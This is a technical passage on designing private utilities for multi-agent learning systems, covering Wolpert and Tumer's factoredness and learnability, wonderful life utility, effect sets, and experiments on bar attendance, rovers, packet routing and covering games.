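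A difference utility does not resolve the conflict here. Clamping $x$ to 0 gives a WLU of $xy - 0$, which equals $G$, and an AU that treats both actions as equally likely also equals $G$. Letting the agent see $y$ before it moves would help much more, since it could then learn to match $y$. Wolpert and Tumer point out that noise does harm both while the agent is learning and when it acts. Even an agent that knew the rule $G = xy$ could not choose well without some information about $y$.

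Wolpert and Tumer therefore advise designers to look for utilities that are both highly factored and easy to learn, and to put more weight on factoredness as the agents approach an equilibrium. This seems sound, because an easily learned utility can produce quick gains early even if it is sometimes wrong, but agents that keep following it may settle at the wrong point.

### The seven-night bar experiment

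The economist W. Brian Arthur introduced the El Farol bar problem in 1994. Before the 60-agent comparison of clamps, Wolpert and colleagues ran a larger version with 168 agents, each choosing one of seven nights every week. A night with $x$ people added $x e^{-x/6}$ to $G$, with a maximum of about 2.2 at the ideal attendance of six.

Putting six agents on every night would take only a quarter of the agents, so the best arrangement overcrowds one night. Six agents attend on each of the other six nights, the remaining 132 attend on the seventh, and $G$ is about 13.2.

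Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night. After every week, it moved its estimate for the night it had attended part of the way towards the reward it had just received. It chose its next night at random but favoured nights with high estimates, more and more strongly as time went on. Wolpert and colleagues ran the experiment 50 times with each of three rewards:

- Equal division gave each agent an equal share of its night's value, which is $e^{-x/6}$.
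- The team game gave every agent the week's $G$, summed over all seven nights.
- The WLU gave each agent $x e^{-x/6} - (x-1)e^{-(x-1)/6}$, the amount its presence added to its night.

Equal division is unfactored, even though the shares add up to $G$. If one of the 132 people on the crowded night in the best arrangement moves to a night with six, that person's share rises from almost nothing to $e^{-7/6}$, or 0.31. But the total value of the night they join falls from 2.21 to 2.18, so $G$ falls by 0.03. The WLU is −0.03 for moving and almost exactly zero for staying, so an agent using the WLU would stay.

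Agents that care only about their own share keep moving to quieter nights until 24 people attend every night and nobody can gain by switching. Each agent's share is then 0.018, and $G$ is $168e^{-4}$, about 3.1. If all 168 agents chose at random every week, $G$ would average about 3.5, because chance would make some nights quieter than others. Selfish learning therefore produces a slightly lower $G$ than no learning, which fits the steady decline that Wolpert and colleagues observed under equal division.

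| Result with all seven nights counting | $G$ for the week |
| --- | --- |
| 24 people on every night | 3.1 |
| Random choice, on average | 3.5 |
| Equal division, typical run at week 2,000 | 3.25 |
| Team game, typical run at week 2,000 | 6.01 |
| WLU, typical run at week 2,000 | 13.05 |
| Best arrangement | 13.2 |

Agents eventually reached the best arrangement with both the team game and the WLU, but the team game was much slower. When all seven nights counted, agents that received $G$ took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as those that received the WLU. Wolpert and colleagues also tried a version in which only one night counted, and the team game took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the WLU.

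Equal division also failed when only one night counted. Agents were rewarded only for attending that night, so every agent had a reason to go. $G$ is practically zero when all 168 attend, but it would be about 15.5 with six agents, since that night had seven times its usual weight.

The team game seems to have been so slow because one agent's move changes $G$ by much less than $G$ varies from week to week. Suppose the agents are spread evenly and one moves from a night with 24 people to another night with 24. The night it leaves improves by 0.058 and the night it joins loses 0.052, so $G$ rises by 0.006. A factored utility therefore rewards the agent for making a crowded night more crowded, which leads toward the best arrangement. But while the agents are choosing more or less at random, $G$ has a standard deviation of about 0.24 from week to week, roughly 40 times the gain from the move.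 The WLU for a given night has a standard deviation of only about 0.03.

Wolpert and colleagues report that the WLU was about 11 times as learnable as $G$. That figure seems to come from a smaller version of the problem, since the formula in the 1999 report gives 11 for 84 agents and an ideal attendance of three, but about 23 for the experiment's 168 agents and ideal attendance of six. The WLU is more learnable because $G$ responds to changes on all seven nights, while an agent's WLU responds only to changes on the night that agent attends, and the subtraction in the WLU cancels most of their effect.

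Wolpert and colleagues used the same learning settings for all three rewards, and those settings might have suited the WLU best. The 60-agent study largely removes this concern, because Wolpert and Tumer chose the amount of random exploration that worked best for each utility and the team game still performed worse. It also performed well over a narrower range of settings. In both studies, the team game performed adequately with few agents but fell further behind as the number of agents grew, while the WLU's performance dropped much less.

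Poor results can come from slow learning, but agents can also get stuck where no single change raises $G$. A test by Wolpert and colleagues in *Improving Search Algorithms* helps separate the two explanations. Twenty agents each chose a bin for one item, aiming to use as few bins as possible. Each bin could hold items with a total size of 12. The agents ran with and without simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid staying stuck.

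| Method | Average bins used after 200 steps | Runs within one bin of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team game | 7.84 | 0% |
| Team game with annealing | 7.84 | 0% |
| WLU | 3.52 | 64% |
| WLU with annealing | 3.32 | 72% |
| Annealing alone | 6.00 | 0% |

Annealing made little difference to either kind of agent, but replacing $G$ with the WLU more than halved the number of bins. Noise in the reward was probably the main obstacle over these 200 steps. All the agents learned from a smoothed version of $G$ that favoured full or empty bins, so the comparison between the two utilities is fair.

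### Grid worlds and rovers

An agent in the bar problem makes one choice and gets its reward immediately. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert tested a harder problem in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. It is a large version of the two-token example, with tokens worth between 0 and 1 scattered over a grid. An agent may have to cross several poor squares to reach a good one, and once it takes a token, no other agent can take that token until the next episode. As before, $G$ is the total value collected.

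In the smaller test, 10 agents made 10 moves each on a 10-by-10 grid. Agents rewarded only for their own tokens did worse than agents moving at random, because they all headed for the same valuable tokens. Agents rewarded with $G$ did better but learned slowly. Agents rewarded with the WLU or an approximate AU came close to the best possible total.

A larger test, with 100 agents making 32 moves each on a 32-by-32 grid, gave similar results, except that the team game performed even worse. When Tumer and colleagues varied the number of agents, the selfish reward and the team game both worked acceptably in small groups but deteriorated as the groups grew, and only the WLU continued to work well.

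AU should have been the most learnable of the four utilities, but it did no better than WLU. An agent that makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, has $4^{10}$ (about a million) possible sequences, and the exact AU averages over all of them. Tumer and colleagues instead averaged over the four directions of the latest move, which lost some of AU's advantage.

Agogino and Tumer tested a more realistic problem with 30 simulated rovers, which started near the middle of a 100-by-115-unit area and moved for 15 time steps. Each rover had four sensors for points of interest, four for other rovers, and a small neural network that turned their readings into a movement, to which 10% noise was added. The value of observing a point fell with the square of the rover's distance from it, with distances below 5 treated as 5. As in Colby and colleagues' rover tests, only the closest observation counted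 towards $G$.

They compared the team game and the WLU with a perfectly learnable reward, which scored each rover as if it were alone. Like the selfish reward in the two-token example, this reward can lead a rover to a valuable point where it adds nothing to $G$ because another rover is already observing that point at close range.

Instead of training the rovers on every candidate reward, Agogino and Tumer first let them move at random and recorded the states they met. They then calculated each reward's learnability and degree of factoredness in those states, and plotted the results according to how close the rover was to points of interest and to other rovers. The plots showed where each reward would cause trouble:

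- The perfectly learnable reward had a low degree of factoredness, and in some regions it pointed the wrong way more often than not.
- The team game was hard to learn from in most places, but learnable enough close to points of interest.
- A version of the WLU that allowed for each rover's limited view was much more factored than the perfectly learnable reward, and more learnable than the full WLU.

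The full WLU requires a rover to know where all the others are, so the limited version is easier to calculate. It is also easier to learn from, probably because rovers out of view no longer add noise to it. According to *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008), this method picked out good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations when the points of interest moved between episodes.

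Researchers still use the rover problem, often in a harder form. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, a point counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it at the same time, and the team gets its reward only at the end of the episode. The WLU helps much less in this version. If a point needs three rovers and only two are there, it adds nothing to $G$, and removing either rover leaves $G$ unchanged, so the point adds nothing to either rover's WLU. Subtracting the clamped term removes noise from $G$, but it cannot add a signal for partial progress when $G$ has none.

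## When a gain now costs value later

In most of the examples so far, an agent's move changed $G$ straight away. A move can also change what happens much later, as when a packet leaves a router busy for the packets behind it. To separate the two, let the reward $r_t$ be the system's score for period $t$ alone, and let the world utility be the sum over the whole history:

$$G(z) = \sum_t r_t(z).$$

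Suppose a move raises the current reward by 3 and lowers the next period's reward by 5, so that $G$ falls by 2. An agent whose private utility is only the current reward will make this move, because that utility leaves out the later loss. An agent whose private utility is $G$ will not.

Giving every agent the current reward $r_t$ as its private utility looks like a team game, because all agents receive the same number. This utility is factored for $r_t$, since the two are the same quantity, but it is unfactored for $G$, because the move above raises $r_t$ by 3 while lowering $G$ by 2. The loss can fall entirely on the agent that made the move.

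### Living extravagantly and paying later

A move can also raise $G$ but leave the same agent worse off later. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a single person for whom $G$ is a steeply discounted sum of lifetime rewards, so each year counts for much less than the year before. The person's private utility at any age is the part of $G$ still to come. Living extravagantly now may raise $G$ even though it lowers the person's private utility later.

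Suppose each year counts half as much as the one before, and an expensive holiday adds 10 to a person's reward this year but takes 15 from next year's. The loss counts as 7.5 today, so $G$ rises by 2.5. Next year, the person's private utility is 15 lower than it would have been, measured in that year's terms.

The private utilities are still factored. The sign condition compares only changes that the agent makes at one moment, and next year the person can no longer cancel the holiday. They will be poorer then, but anything they do to raise the rest of their lifetime utility will also raise $G$. Their remaining options will have the same order under both utilities, because the discount multiplies the values of all those options by the same factor.

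Whether the holiday was a good idea depends on the discount. If every year counted equally, the holiday would lower $G$ by 5, and a factored utility would discourage it. A designer who cares about later years has to give those years weight in $G$, because a factored utility reflects only the weights already there.

### A router that slows its own later packets

Load balancing is a routing method that minimises the total cost of all current traffic. It would solve the problem of the two routers sharing a queue, because X would count the delay its packet causes Y. Wolpert and Tumer prove that load balancing can still do worse than necessary over time. Their proof uses a single router with no other traffic.

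The router sends one packet per time step, by link A or link B. Costs depend on its own recent traffic, as they would if queues took time to clear. If a share $x$ of its last $W$ packets went by A, the next packet costs $x^2$ on A and $1 - x$ on B. A router that balances current costs picks whichever link is cheaper at the moment, so the share settles where

$$x^2 = 1 - x,$$

which gives $x = 0.618$. Every packet then costs 0.382.

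To find the best share, we need the average cost per packet over the long run. A share $x$ of the packets pay $x^2$ and the rest pay $1 - x$, so the average is

$$x \cdot x^2 + (1 - x)(1 - x) = x^3 + (1 - x)^2.$$

This is lowest when $3x^2 = 2(1 - x)$, or $x = 0.549$.

| Share of packets on A | Cost on A | Cost on B | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.618 (equal current costs) | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
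| 0.549 (best in the long run) | 0.301 | 0.451 | 0.369 |

Balancing current costs makes packets about 3.6% more expensive than they need to be. At the best share, link A is cheaper by 0.150, so a router that looks only at current costs will send its next packet that way. But the packet then counts towards $x$ for the next $W$ steps. If the router's later choices stay the same, each later packet on A costs about $2x/W$ more, and each later packet on B costs $1/W$ less. Over all $W$ packets, the added cost is

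$$x \cdot 2x - (1 - x) = 2x^2 - (1 - x).$$

At $x = 0.549$ this also comes to 0.150, which cancels the immediate saving. At $x = 0.618$ there is no immediate saving, and choosing A over B adds 0.382 to later costs, equal to the packet's own cost. The formula does not depend on the window length $W$, so spreading the after-effect over a longer period makes it harder to notice but does not reduce its total.

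In practice $x$ fluctuates as packets enter and leave the window, and Wolpert and Tumer check that this does not change the conclusion. They consider routers that choose A whenever the number of recent packets on A is at or below some threshold. That number changes by at most one per step, so once it reaches the threshold, it stays within one packet of that value. With a window of 1,000 packets, the cost per packet is at least 0.380 under load balancing and at most 0.371 under the best threshold.

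### The effect set

A difference utility can account for later effects, but the designer must choose carefully what to clamp. If the designer removes only the agent's current action, its consequences stay in the recorded history, like a traffic jam that remains after the driver who caused it is deleted. The subtracted term then still changes with the agent's action, so the one-line proof that a difference utility is factored fails.

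Wolpert and Tumer solve this by clamping the consequences too. The effect set of agent $i$ at time $\tau$, written $E_i$ here, contains every state in the system, at $\tau$ or later, that would change if agent $i$'s state at $\tau$ changed. It usually includes the agent's own later states. An agent may affect a state in only some histories. For example, a packet at A delays a later packet only if the later packet also goes to A. The designer should therefore include a state if agent $i$ could affect it in at least one history the dynamics allow.

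Let $\mathrm{CL}_{E_i}(z)$ be the history $z$ with a fixed value in place of every state in the effect set and everything else left alone. The effect-set WLU is

$$g_i(z) = G(z) - G\big(\mathrm{CL}_{E_i}(z)\big).$$

Wolpert and Tumer proved that this utility is factored at time $\tau$ whatever the system's dynamics. To see why, let $z$ be the actual history and $z'$ the history that would follow if only agent $i$'s state at $\tau$ were different. States outside $E_i$ are the same in both histories, by the definition of the effect set. Clamping sets the states inside $E_i$ to the same fixed values in both. The clamped histories are therefore identical, so the subtracted term does not change and $g_i$ changes by exactly as much as $G$.

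The proof works for any dynamics because they affect it only by determining which states belong to the set. The designer needs to know what the agent can affect, but not how strongly or in which direction.

By the same reasoning, the utility $3G + 5y$ is still factored when $y$ comes after agent $i$'s move, as long as $y$ is outside agent $i$'s effect set.

The proof also holds if the designer clamps more states than necessary. If the designer clamps the entire history, the subtracted term is a constant, and each agent in effect plays a team game. But a large clamped set usually cancels less of the variation that other agents cause, which leaves the agent's utility noisier. The ideal set is the smallest one that contains every state the agent affects. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes clamp even fewer states, leaving out those through which the agent has little effect on $G$. The resulting utility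 isn't quite factored, but it is easier to learn.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, address the same problem by sorting agents into groups and clamping every agent in a group across all time. They call a system "constraint-aligned" if a change in one group never affects agents outside it at later times. In such a system, each group's WLU is factored. If groups do affect one another later, WLU is no longer guaranteed to be factored.

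The bar problem nearly meets this condition. One agent's choice of night changes other agents' rewards, which changes what they learn and which nights they choose in later weeks. Wolpert and colleagues ignored this and treated an agent's own future choices as its whole effect set. Agents using the WLU still reached the best arrangement, so the influence through other agents' learning was probably too weak to matter there.

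### Paying a leader for the wrong night

Wolpert and colleagues designed the leader-follower problem so that bad guesses about effect sets would hurt performance. Each leader picks a night to attend the bar, and its two followers always attend on the same night. Write $R_{abc}$ for the reward when the leader attends on night $a$ and the followers on nights $b$ and $c$. $G$ is the sum of these rewards over all leaders and weeks.

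Suppose there are only two nights, 0 and 1, with $R_{111} = 1$ and $R_{000} = 0$. The leader should pick night 1. The leader's effect set includes both followers' attendance, so the correct WLU clamps all three agents to night 0. The subtracted term is always $R_{000} = 0$, so the leader receives a utility of 1 for picking night 1 and 0 for picking night 0.

Now suppose the designer leaves the followers out of the set. When the leader picks night 1, clamping moves the leader to night 0 but leaves the followers on night 1, so the subtracted term is $R_{011}$. If $R_{011} = 3$, the leader receives 1 − 3 = −2 for choosing the right night.

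| Leader's choice | Actual reward | WLU with followers in the set | WLU with followers left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Night 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The value of $R_{011}$ can never affect $G$, because the followers never leave their leader, but any value above 1 makes the wrong night more rewarding. This qualifies the advantage that Wolpert and Tumer see in clamping to impossible states. It doesn't matter whether the clamped history could happen when the effect set is complete, but when the set is incomplete, the agent's reward can depend on the value of $G$ in situations that the designer had no reason to think about.

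### Correcting effect sets during the run

Wolpert and Tumer then tested whether a program could repair bad effect sets while the agents were learning. They used seven nights and gave every agent a random initial guess at its effect set. After a set number of weeks, the program used the attendance records to calculate how closely each pair of agents' choices were correlated. It then gave each agent a new effect set containing the two agents whose choices correlated most closely with its own. Wolpert and Tumer call this outer layer of learning "macrolearning" and the agents' own learning "microlearning".

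One set of experiments used rewards chosen so that leaders whose effect sets left out their followers would drive $G$ to its minimum. Performance started badly and got worse, and random effect sets did only slightly better than sets with no followers. When the program corrected the sets at week 500, performance jumped almost at once and later reached the optimum.

In another set of runs, the rewards were random and the correction came at week 2,000. Performance dipped briefly and then rose to the optimum. Without the correction, performance stayed at the same level. Both results are averages over 50 runs.

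These experiments confirm the theorem clearly, since only what the designer clamped changed. But they are a much easier test of the correction method than a real network would be, because the followers copied their leader perfectly, so the correlations could hardly have been stronger, and the program looked for exactly two agents, the true number of followers. In a real network, two routers may behave alike because both respond to the same rush of traffic, even though neither affects the other. Adding such a router to an effect set would only increase the noise, unless the set has a fixed size, in which case it could also push out a router that belongs there.

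### Packet-routing simulations

Routing is a harder test, because a packet's effects spread along its whole path. In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert and colleagues compared three methods on two small networks, with 50 runs at each level of traffic. The first was a shortest-path algorithm that knew the latest loads on every router. The second used the WLU and had the same knowledge. In the third, each router learned from experience which choices gave a high WLU.

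Each packet carried a running total of the WLU terms from the routers it passed, and its destination sent the total back, so no central computer was needed to tell the routers their rewards.

Delays with shortest-path routing were on average 12.5% longer than with the full-knowledge WLU method, and the learning routers closed about 36% of that gap. With medium traffic on the larger network, for example, average delays were 4.37 for shortest-path routing, 3.96 for the WLU with full knowledge and 4.19 for the learning routers. Wolpert and colleagues probably overstate the full-knowledge result when they call it the theoretical optimum, because delays depended on traffic over the previous 50 steps. The load-balancing example shows how such after-effects can make the best current choice a poor one over time.

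Wolpert and Tumer then tested networks of 5 to 18 routers, each with and without extra links that could cause Braess' paradox, in which a new link raises everyone's costs. Traffic entered in waves, each reaching its destinations before the next began. The cost of passing through a router depended on its average load over a window of time, so one wave could raise the cost for later waves.

Working out the true effect set would have required tracing every path a packet might have taken. As a rough substitute, Wolpert and Tumer clamped all of the current wave's traffic to the same destination. This includes routers that the agent may not affect, which adds noise, and leaves out how other routers might learn or reroute in response.

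The reward also leaves out the cost to later waves. Wolpert and Tumer made this simplification so that each router could receive its reward right after a wave, without waiting for the whole window to pass. If loads elsewhere stay steady from one wave to the next, as they assume, the reward is factored for the cost of the current wave. It is unfactored for the total cost over all waves, like the current-cost rule in the load-balancing example. The simulations therefore test whether routers can avoid harming other traffic in the same wave, but provide little evidence about whether counting later harm would help.

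The table gives selected average costs per packet over 20 runs. Hex has the same layout as the network with the six travellers.

| Network and load at each source | Shortest path, original links | Shortest path, extra links | Learned WLU, original links | Learned WLU, extra links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bootes, 1 and 1 | 6.35 | 8.35 | 6.35 | 5.93 |
| Bootes, 2 and 1 | 8.07 | 10.40 | 8.07 | 7.88 |
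| Hex, 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| Hex, 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |
| Butterfly, 3, 2 and 1 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Ray, 2 and 2 | 143.6 | 124.4 | 143.7 | 126.9 |
| Ray, 4 and 4 | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |
| Ray, 6 and 6 | 186.7 | 205.1 | 187.4 | 191.6 |

Wolpert and Tumer report that shortest-path costs were up to 32% higher than costs with the WLU. The 32% figure matches their results for the Bootes network with loads of 2 and 1, but with loads of 1 and 1 the gap is 41%. Across the 26 combinations of network, cost function and load that they tabulate, the extra links raised costs in 18 under shortest-path routing and in five under the learned WLU. The largest increase was about 31% for shortest paths and 7% for the WLU. When traffic was light, the extra links often lowered costs under both methods, and shortest-path routing sometimes did slightly better than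 the WLU.

Each learning router predicted the reward for a choice from the most similar load in its past records, and it did no exploration. To imitate a better learning program, Wolpert and Tumer let the full-knowledge WLU algorithm make some of the decisions. They call this share "steering" and set it to 0.5 for all the results in the table. The learning routers thus had help from an algorithm with access to the load on every router, although Wolpert and Tumer describe them as working with less information than the shortest-path routers.

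Without steering, the learning routers did about as well as shortest-path routing on Hex and worse on Ray, where many more routers had a choice of links. On Bootes and Butterfly, very little steering was enough. The simulations are good evidence that the WLU is a better goal for a router than its own packets' delay, but much weaker evidence that routers can learn to pursue it from local information alone.

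### Systems that evolve by a known rule

Clamping the full effect set may compare the actual outcome with one far from anything the system would do. A more natural comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at the start, but finding that out normally takes a fresh run of the system for every agent. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, show how to avoid the extra runs when the system is Markovian, meaning its next state depends only on its current one, and the designer knows the rule by which it evolves.

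The simplest case is linear. Let $a$ list the agents' initial actions, and let the matrix $C$ turn them into the final state $s = Ca$. Setting agent $i$'s action to zero at the start would have led to

$$s^{(i)} = s - a_i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the column of $C$ that describes agent $i$'s influence. The agent can thus start from the final state that actually occurred and subtract its own contribution. The result does not depend on the agent's action, so $G(s) - G(s^{(i)})$ is a difference utility and is factored.

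For example, suppose two agents choose $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the final state is the pair of numbers $(2a_1 + a_2, a_1 + 3a_2)$. If both actions are 1, the final state is (3, 4). Agent 1 subtracts its column of coefficients, (2, 1), and gets (1, 3), which is what a new run with $a_1 = 0$ would give. If $G$ is the product of the two numbers, agent 1's utility is 12 − 3 = 9.

This method requires more knowledge than the effect-set WLU, because the designer has to know how strongly each agent affects the final state. In return, it credits an agent's early action with its actual later consequences. With a quadratic rule, the agent has to subtract one term for every other agent it interacts with, instead of a single column.

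Wolpert and Lawson tested the method with 50 agents and a $G$ made up of randomly weighted products of pairs of final states. They also tried versions in which agents could observe only 75% or 25% of the final state. There are two ways to build a utility from partial observations:

- A central source broadcasts the true $G$, and the agent subtracts a clamped term that it computes from the part it can see. This utility is factored, but the clamped term cannot cancel noise from the part that the agent can't see.
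- The agent computes both terms from what it can see. More of the noise cancels, but the utility is unfactored because it misses the agent's effect on everything else.

With linear dynamics, all of these utilities did better than a team game in which agents received the full $G$. The unfactored versions consistently beat the factored ones with the same observations, even though the unfactored versions' degree of factoredness fell to roughly 90%. Wolpert and Lawson attribute this advantage to faster progress soon after the initial training period, when lower noise matters most.

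For other nonlinear rules, the clamped final state can be estimated from how quickly the actual final state changes with the agent's action. This works best when each action is a small step, and in general it makes the utility only approximately factored. In one test, each agent could raise or lower a number slightly, or leave it alone. Agents in the team game chose no better than at random, with an average intelligence of about 0.67, while those using the difference utility with full observation chose much better.

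Giving up factoredness to reduce noise worked less reliably here. When Wolpert and Lawson changed the rule so that most directions led downhill, $G$ fell over time under the team game and under three of the four utilities with partial observations. One of the two unfactored utilities still did about as well as full observation, but the other did worst.

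## What factoredness does not guarantee

In one of Wolpert and Lawson's tests, $G$ fell over time even though every agent was trying to maximise $G$ itself. The sign condition does not rule this out, because it compares two joint states that differ in one agent's move, assumes that the agent knows the outcome of each, and takes $G$ as given. A factored system can do badly when any of these assumptions fails, and can get stuck even when they all hold.

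### Equilibria that no single agent can improve

Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both receive $G$:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 0 | 6 |

If both agents have chosen B, $G$ is 6. An agent that switches alone lowers $G$ to 0, so both stay at B, although they would reach 10 by switching together. Replacing $G$ with the WLU or any other factored utility doesn't help, because every factored utility ranks an agent's moves in the same order as $G$ and so has the same equilibria. The loss also has no limit, since both choosing B would still be an equilibrium if it were worth 0.01 instead of 6.

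Wolpert and Tumer describe the equilibria of a factored system as "local maxima of $G$". This is true if two joint choices count as neighbours only when they differ in one agent's move. For example, both neighbours of (B, B) have a $G$ of 0, and (A, A) is not a neighbour.

An equilibrium can fail to be a local maximum of $G$, because a local maximum must be at least as high as every nearby point. Suppose one agent sets $x$, the other sets $y$, and $G = 3xy - x^2 - y^2$. At $x = y = 0$, any change by one agent alone lowers $G$, so this is an equilibrium. But if both agents move to 0.1, $G$ rises from 0 to 0.01, and smaller equal steps also raise it. Wolpert wrote in 2003 that the equilibria are maxima along each agent's own coordinate, but not necessarily in "off-axis directions".

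A factored system with finitely many joint choices always has at least one equilibrium that maximizes $G$, because no agent can raise $G$ when it is already at its highest. Whether learning agents reach it depends on where they start. If one agent expects the other to choose A with probability $p$, then A is worth $10p$ on average and B is worth $6(1-p)$, so A is better once $p$ exceeds 0.375. Agents that begin by choosing at random will therefore move towards A. Agents that have already settled on B will each switch only after seeing the other try A more than 37.5% of the time.

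Wolpert treats the risk of settling at a poor equilibrium as a problem for search methods, which have to balance trying new moves against repeating good ones.

### Agents that move at the same time

Let $G$ be 2 if two agents both stay where they are, 3 if exactly one moves, and 0 if both move. In a team game, the private utilities are factored, and each agent expects to gain 1 by moving. If they act at the same time, both move and $G$ falls to 0. Factoredness doesn't rule this out, because it only covers changes made by one agent while the other's action stays fixed.

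From the new position, either agent could raise $G$ from 0 to 3 by moving back alone. But if both respond at once again, both move back and $G$ returns to 2. $G$ can alternate between 2 and 0 forever without reaching 3.

The agents can solve this problem by taking turns. Once the first has moved, the second stays, because moving would lower $G$ from 3 to 0. Paccagnan and Marden (2018) rely on turns in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, where agents that update one at a time, in a fixed order, reach an equilibrium after finitely many rounds.

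Agents that cannot coordinate their turns can instead decide at random whether to move. If each agent acts on its best response with probability 1/2, exactly one of them moves in half of all periods, so they take two periods on average to reach 3. Something similar may explain why the agents in the seven-night bar experiment did so well with the WLU even though they all chose at once. Gradual learning and random exploration probably kept them from all reacting in the same way.

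### Choosing between uncertain outcomes

Suppose $G$ is never negative and an agent's private utility is $\sqrt{G}$. This is factored, because the square root always rises with $G$. The agent has to choose between a safe action and a gamble that depends on a coin toss:

| Action | $G$ if heads | $G$ if tails | Mean $G$ | Mean $\sqrt{G}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gamble | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

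The agent takes the safe action, although the gamble has the higher mean $G$. The sign condition still holds for each side of the coin, since the gamble is better by both measures on heads and worse by both on tails. But an agent that chooses before the toss has to weigh the sizes of the gain and the loss, and the square root shrinks the gain from 5 to 1 but the loss only from 4 to 2.

Difference utilities avoid this problem because they leave the sizes of gains and losses unchanged. If agent $i$ takes action $a$, its expected utility is

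$$E[g_i \mid a] = E[G \mid a] - E[D_i].$$

The subtracted term $D_i$ depends only on things the agent's action cannot change, which here include the coin. Its mean is therefore the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions by mean $G$. The utility $3G + 5y$ gives the same ranking, because it multiplies every gain and loss in $G$ by the same positive number.

Wolpert's broader 2003 definition of a difference utility lets the designer multiply the whole difference by a positive factor that depends on the other agents' choices. The result is still factored, but the factor can change how an agent ranks gambles. Suppose another agent's choice decides whether the gamble yields 9 or 0, each with probability one half, and the factor is 1 when it yields 9 and 2 when it yields 0. With nothing subtracted, the factor raises the safe action's mean utility from 4 to (4 + 8)/2 = 6, while the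 gamble's stays at 4.5.

Even an ordinary difference utility works only if the agent shares the designer's beliefs about the odds. An agent that puts the chance of heads at 40% expects the gamble to yield 3.6, so it plays safe, even in a team game. Learning agents estimate the odds from past rewards, so they can make this mistake after a few unlucky trials.

### How an unfactored utility can do better

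Two agents each choose a site to visit. Agent 1 can visit site a, worth 1, or site b, worth 0.9. Agent 2 can visit site a or site c, worth 0.1. A site counts once towards $G$ however many agents visit it. Under the WLU with "absent" as the clamp, an agent receives the full value of its site if no other agent visits it, and nothing otherwise. Under equal sharing, the visitors to a site split its value equally.

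| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | $G$ | WLU of agents 1 and 2 | Equal shares of agents 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | c | 1.1 | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0.1 |
| a | a | 1.0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| b | a | 1.9 | 0.9, 1 | 0.9, 1 |
| b | c | 1.0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |

Suppose agent 1 starts at a and agent 2 starts at c. Under the WLU, agent 1's utility would drop from 1 to 0.9 if it moved to b, and agent 2's would drop from 0.1 to 0 if it moved to a. Both stay, so $G$ remains at 1.1.

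Under equal sharing, agent 2 joins site a because half of 1 is more than 0.1. This lowers $G$ to 1.0, so equal sharing is unfactored. But agent 1 now receives only 0.5 and moves to b, where it gets 0.9. $G$ rises to 1.9, the highest possible value, and neither agent can gain by moving again.

A factored utility never rewards the first of these steps, because that step lowers $G$. Equal sharing permits the step, which causes a small temporary loss but leads agent 1 to leave a site it didn't need. The agents still cannot cycle, because the game is a potential game and its potential rises with each step, from 1.1 to 1.5 to 1.9.

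Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games*, give a similar example with two agents and three sites. The agents reach only about half of the best total in a team game, but all of it with an unfactored utility.

An unfactored utility can also lead the agents stuck at B in the first example to switch to A. Suppose the designer gives each agent a utility of 10 for choosing A and 6 for choosing B, whatever the other agent does. The first agent to switch lowers $G$ from 6 to 0, but the second then raises it to 10.

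Cases where equal sharing does worse are just as easy to find. Suppose both agents can use site a, worth 1, and each also has a site of its own worth 0.4. Under equal sharing, both go to a and get 0.5 each, so $G$ is 1. Under the WLU, an agent gets nothing for sharing a, so one of them leaves for its own site and $G$ is 1.4. The designer therefore needs a way to compare utilities across many possible situations.

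### Guarantees for the worst and best equilibria

The site examples are covering games, in which each agent chooses from its own list of options and $G$ is the total value of the sites with at least one visitor. Researchers usually assume that the designer must fix a sharing rule before knowing the agents, the sites or the lists. The rule sets the fraction $f(j)$ of a site's value that each visitor receives when the site has $j$ visitors. Equal sharing has $f(j) = 1/j$, and the WLU has $f(1) = 1$ and $f(j) = 0$ for $j \geq 2$.

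In selfish routing, the objective is to minimize total travel time, so the price of anarchy is at least 1 and lower is better. When $G$ measures benefits, the price of anarchy is $G$ at the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible $G$, so it is at most 1 and higher is better. The price of stability is the same ratio with the best equilibrium in place of the worst.

Vetta proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is at least one half in a class of games he called valid utility games. In these games $G$ is submodular, meaning that each additional contribution adds no more than it would have added earlier. Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, points out that a covering game belongs to this class if the sharing rule meets three conditions:

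- A lone visitor receives the full value of the site.
- An agent's share never rises when more agents arrive.
- The visitors' shares never add up to more than the site is worth.

When each agent visits one site, the best arrangement is worth at most twice the value $G$ of any equilibrium. Some sites that the best arrangement uses may be empty in the equilibrium. The agent that the best arrangement assigns to such a site could switch to it and receive its full value, so that agent must already receive at least as much. The agents' combined gain is therefore at least the total value of these empty sites. The agents at a site together receive no more than its value, so their combined gain is at most $G$, and the empty sites are worth at most $G$. The other sites in the best arrangement are occupied in the equilibrium, so they are also worth at most $G$, and the total is at most $2G$.

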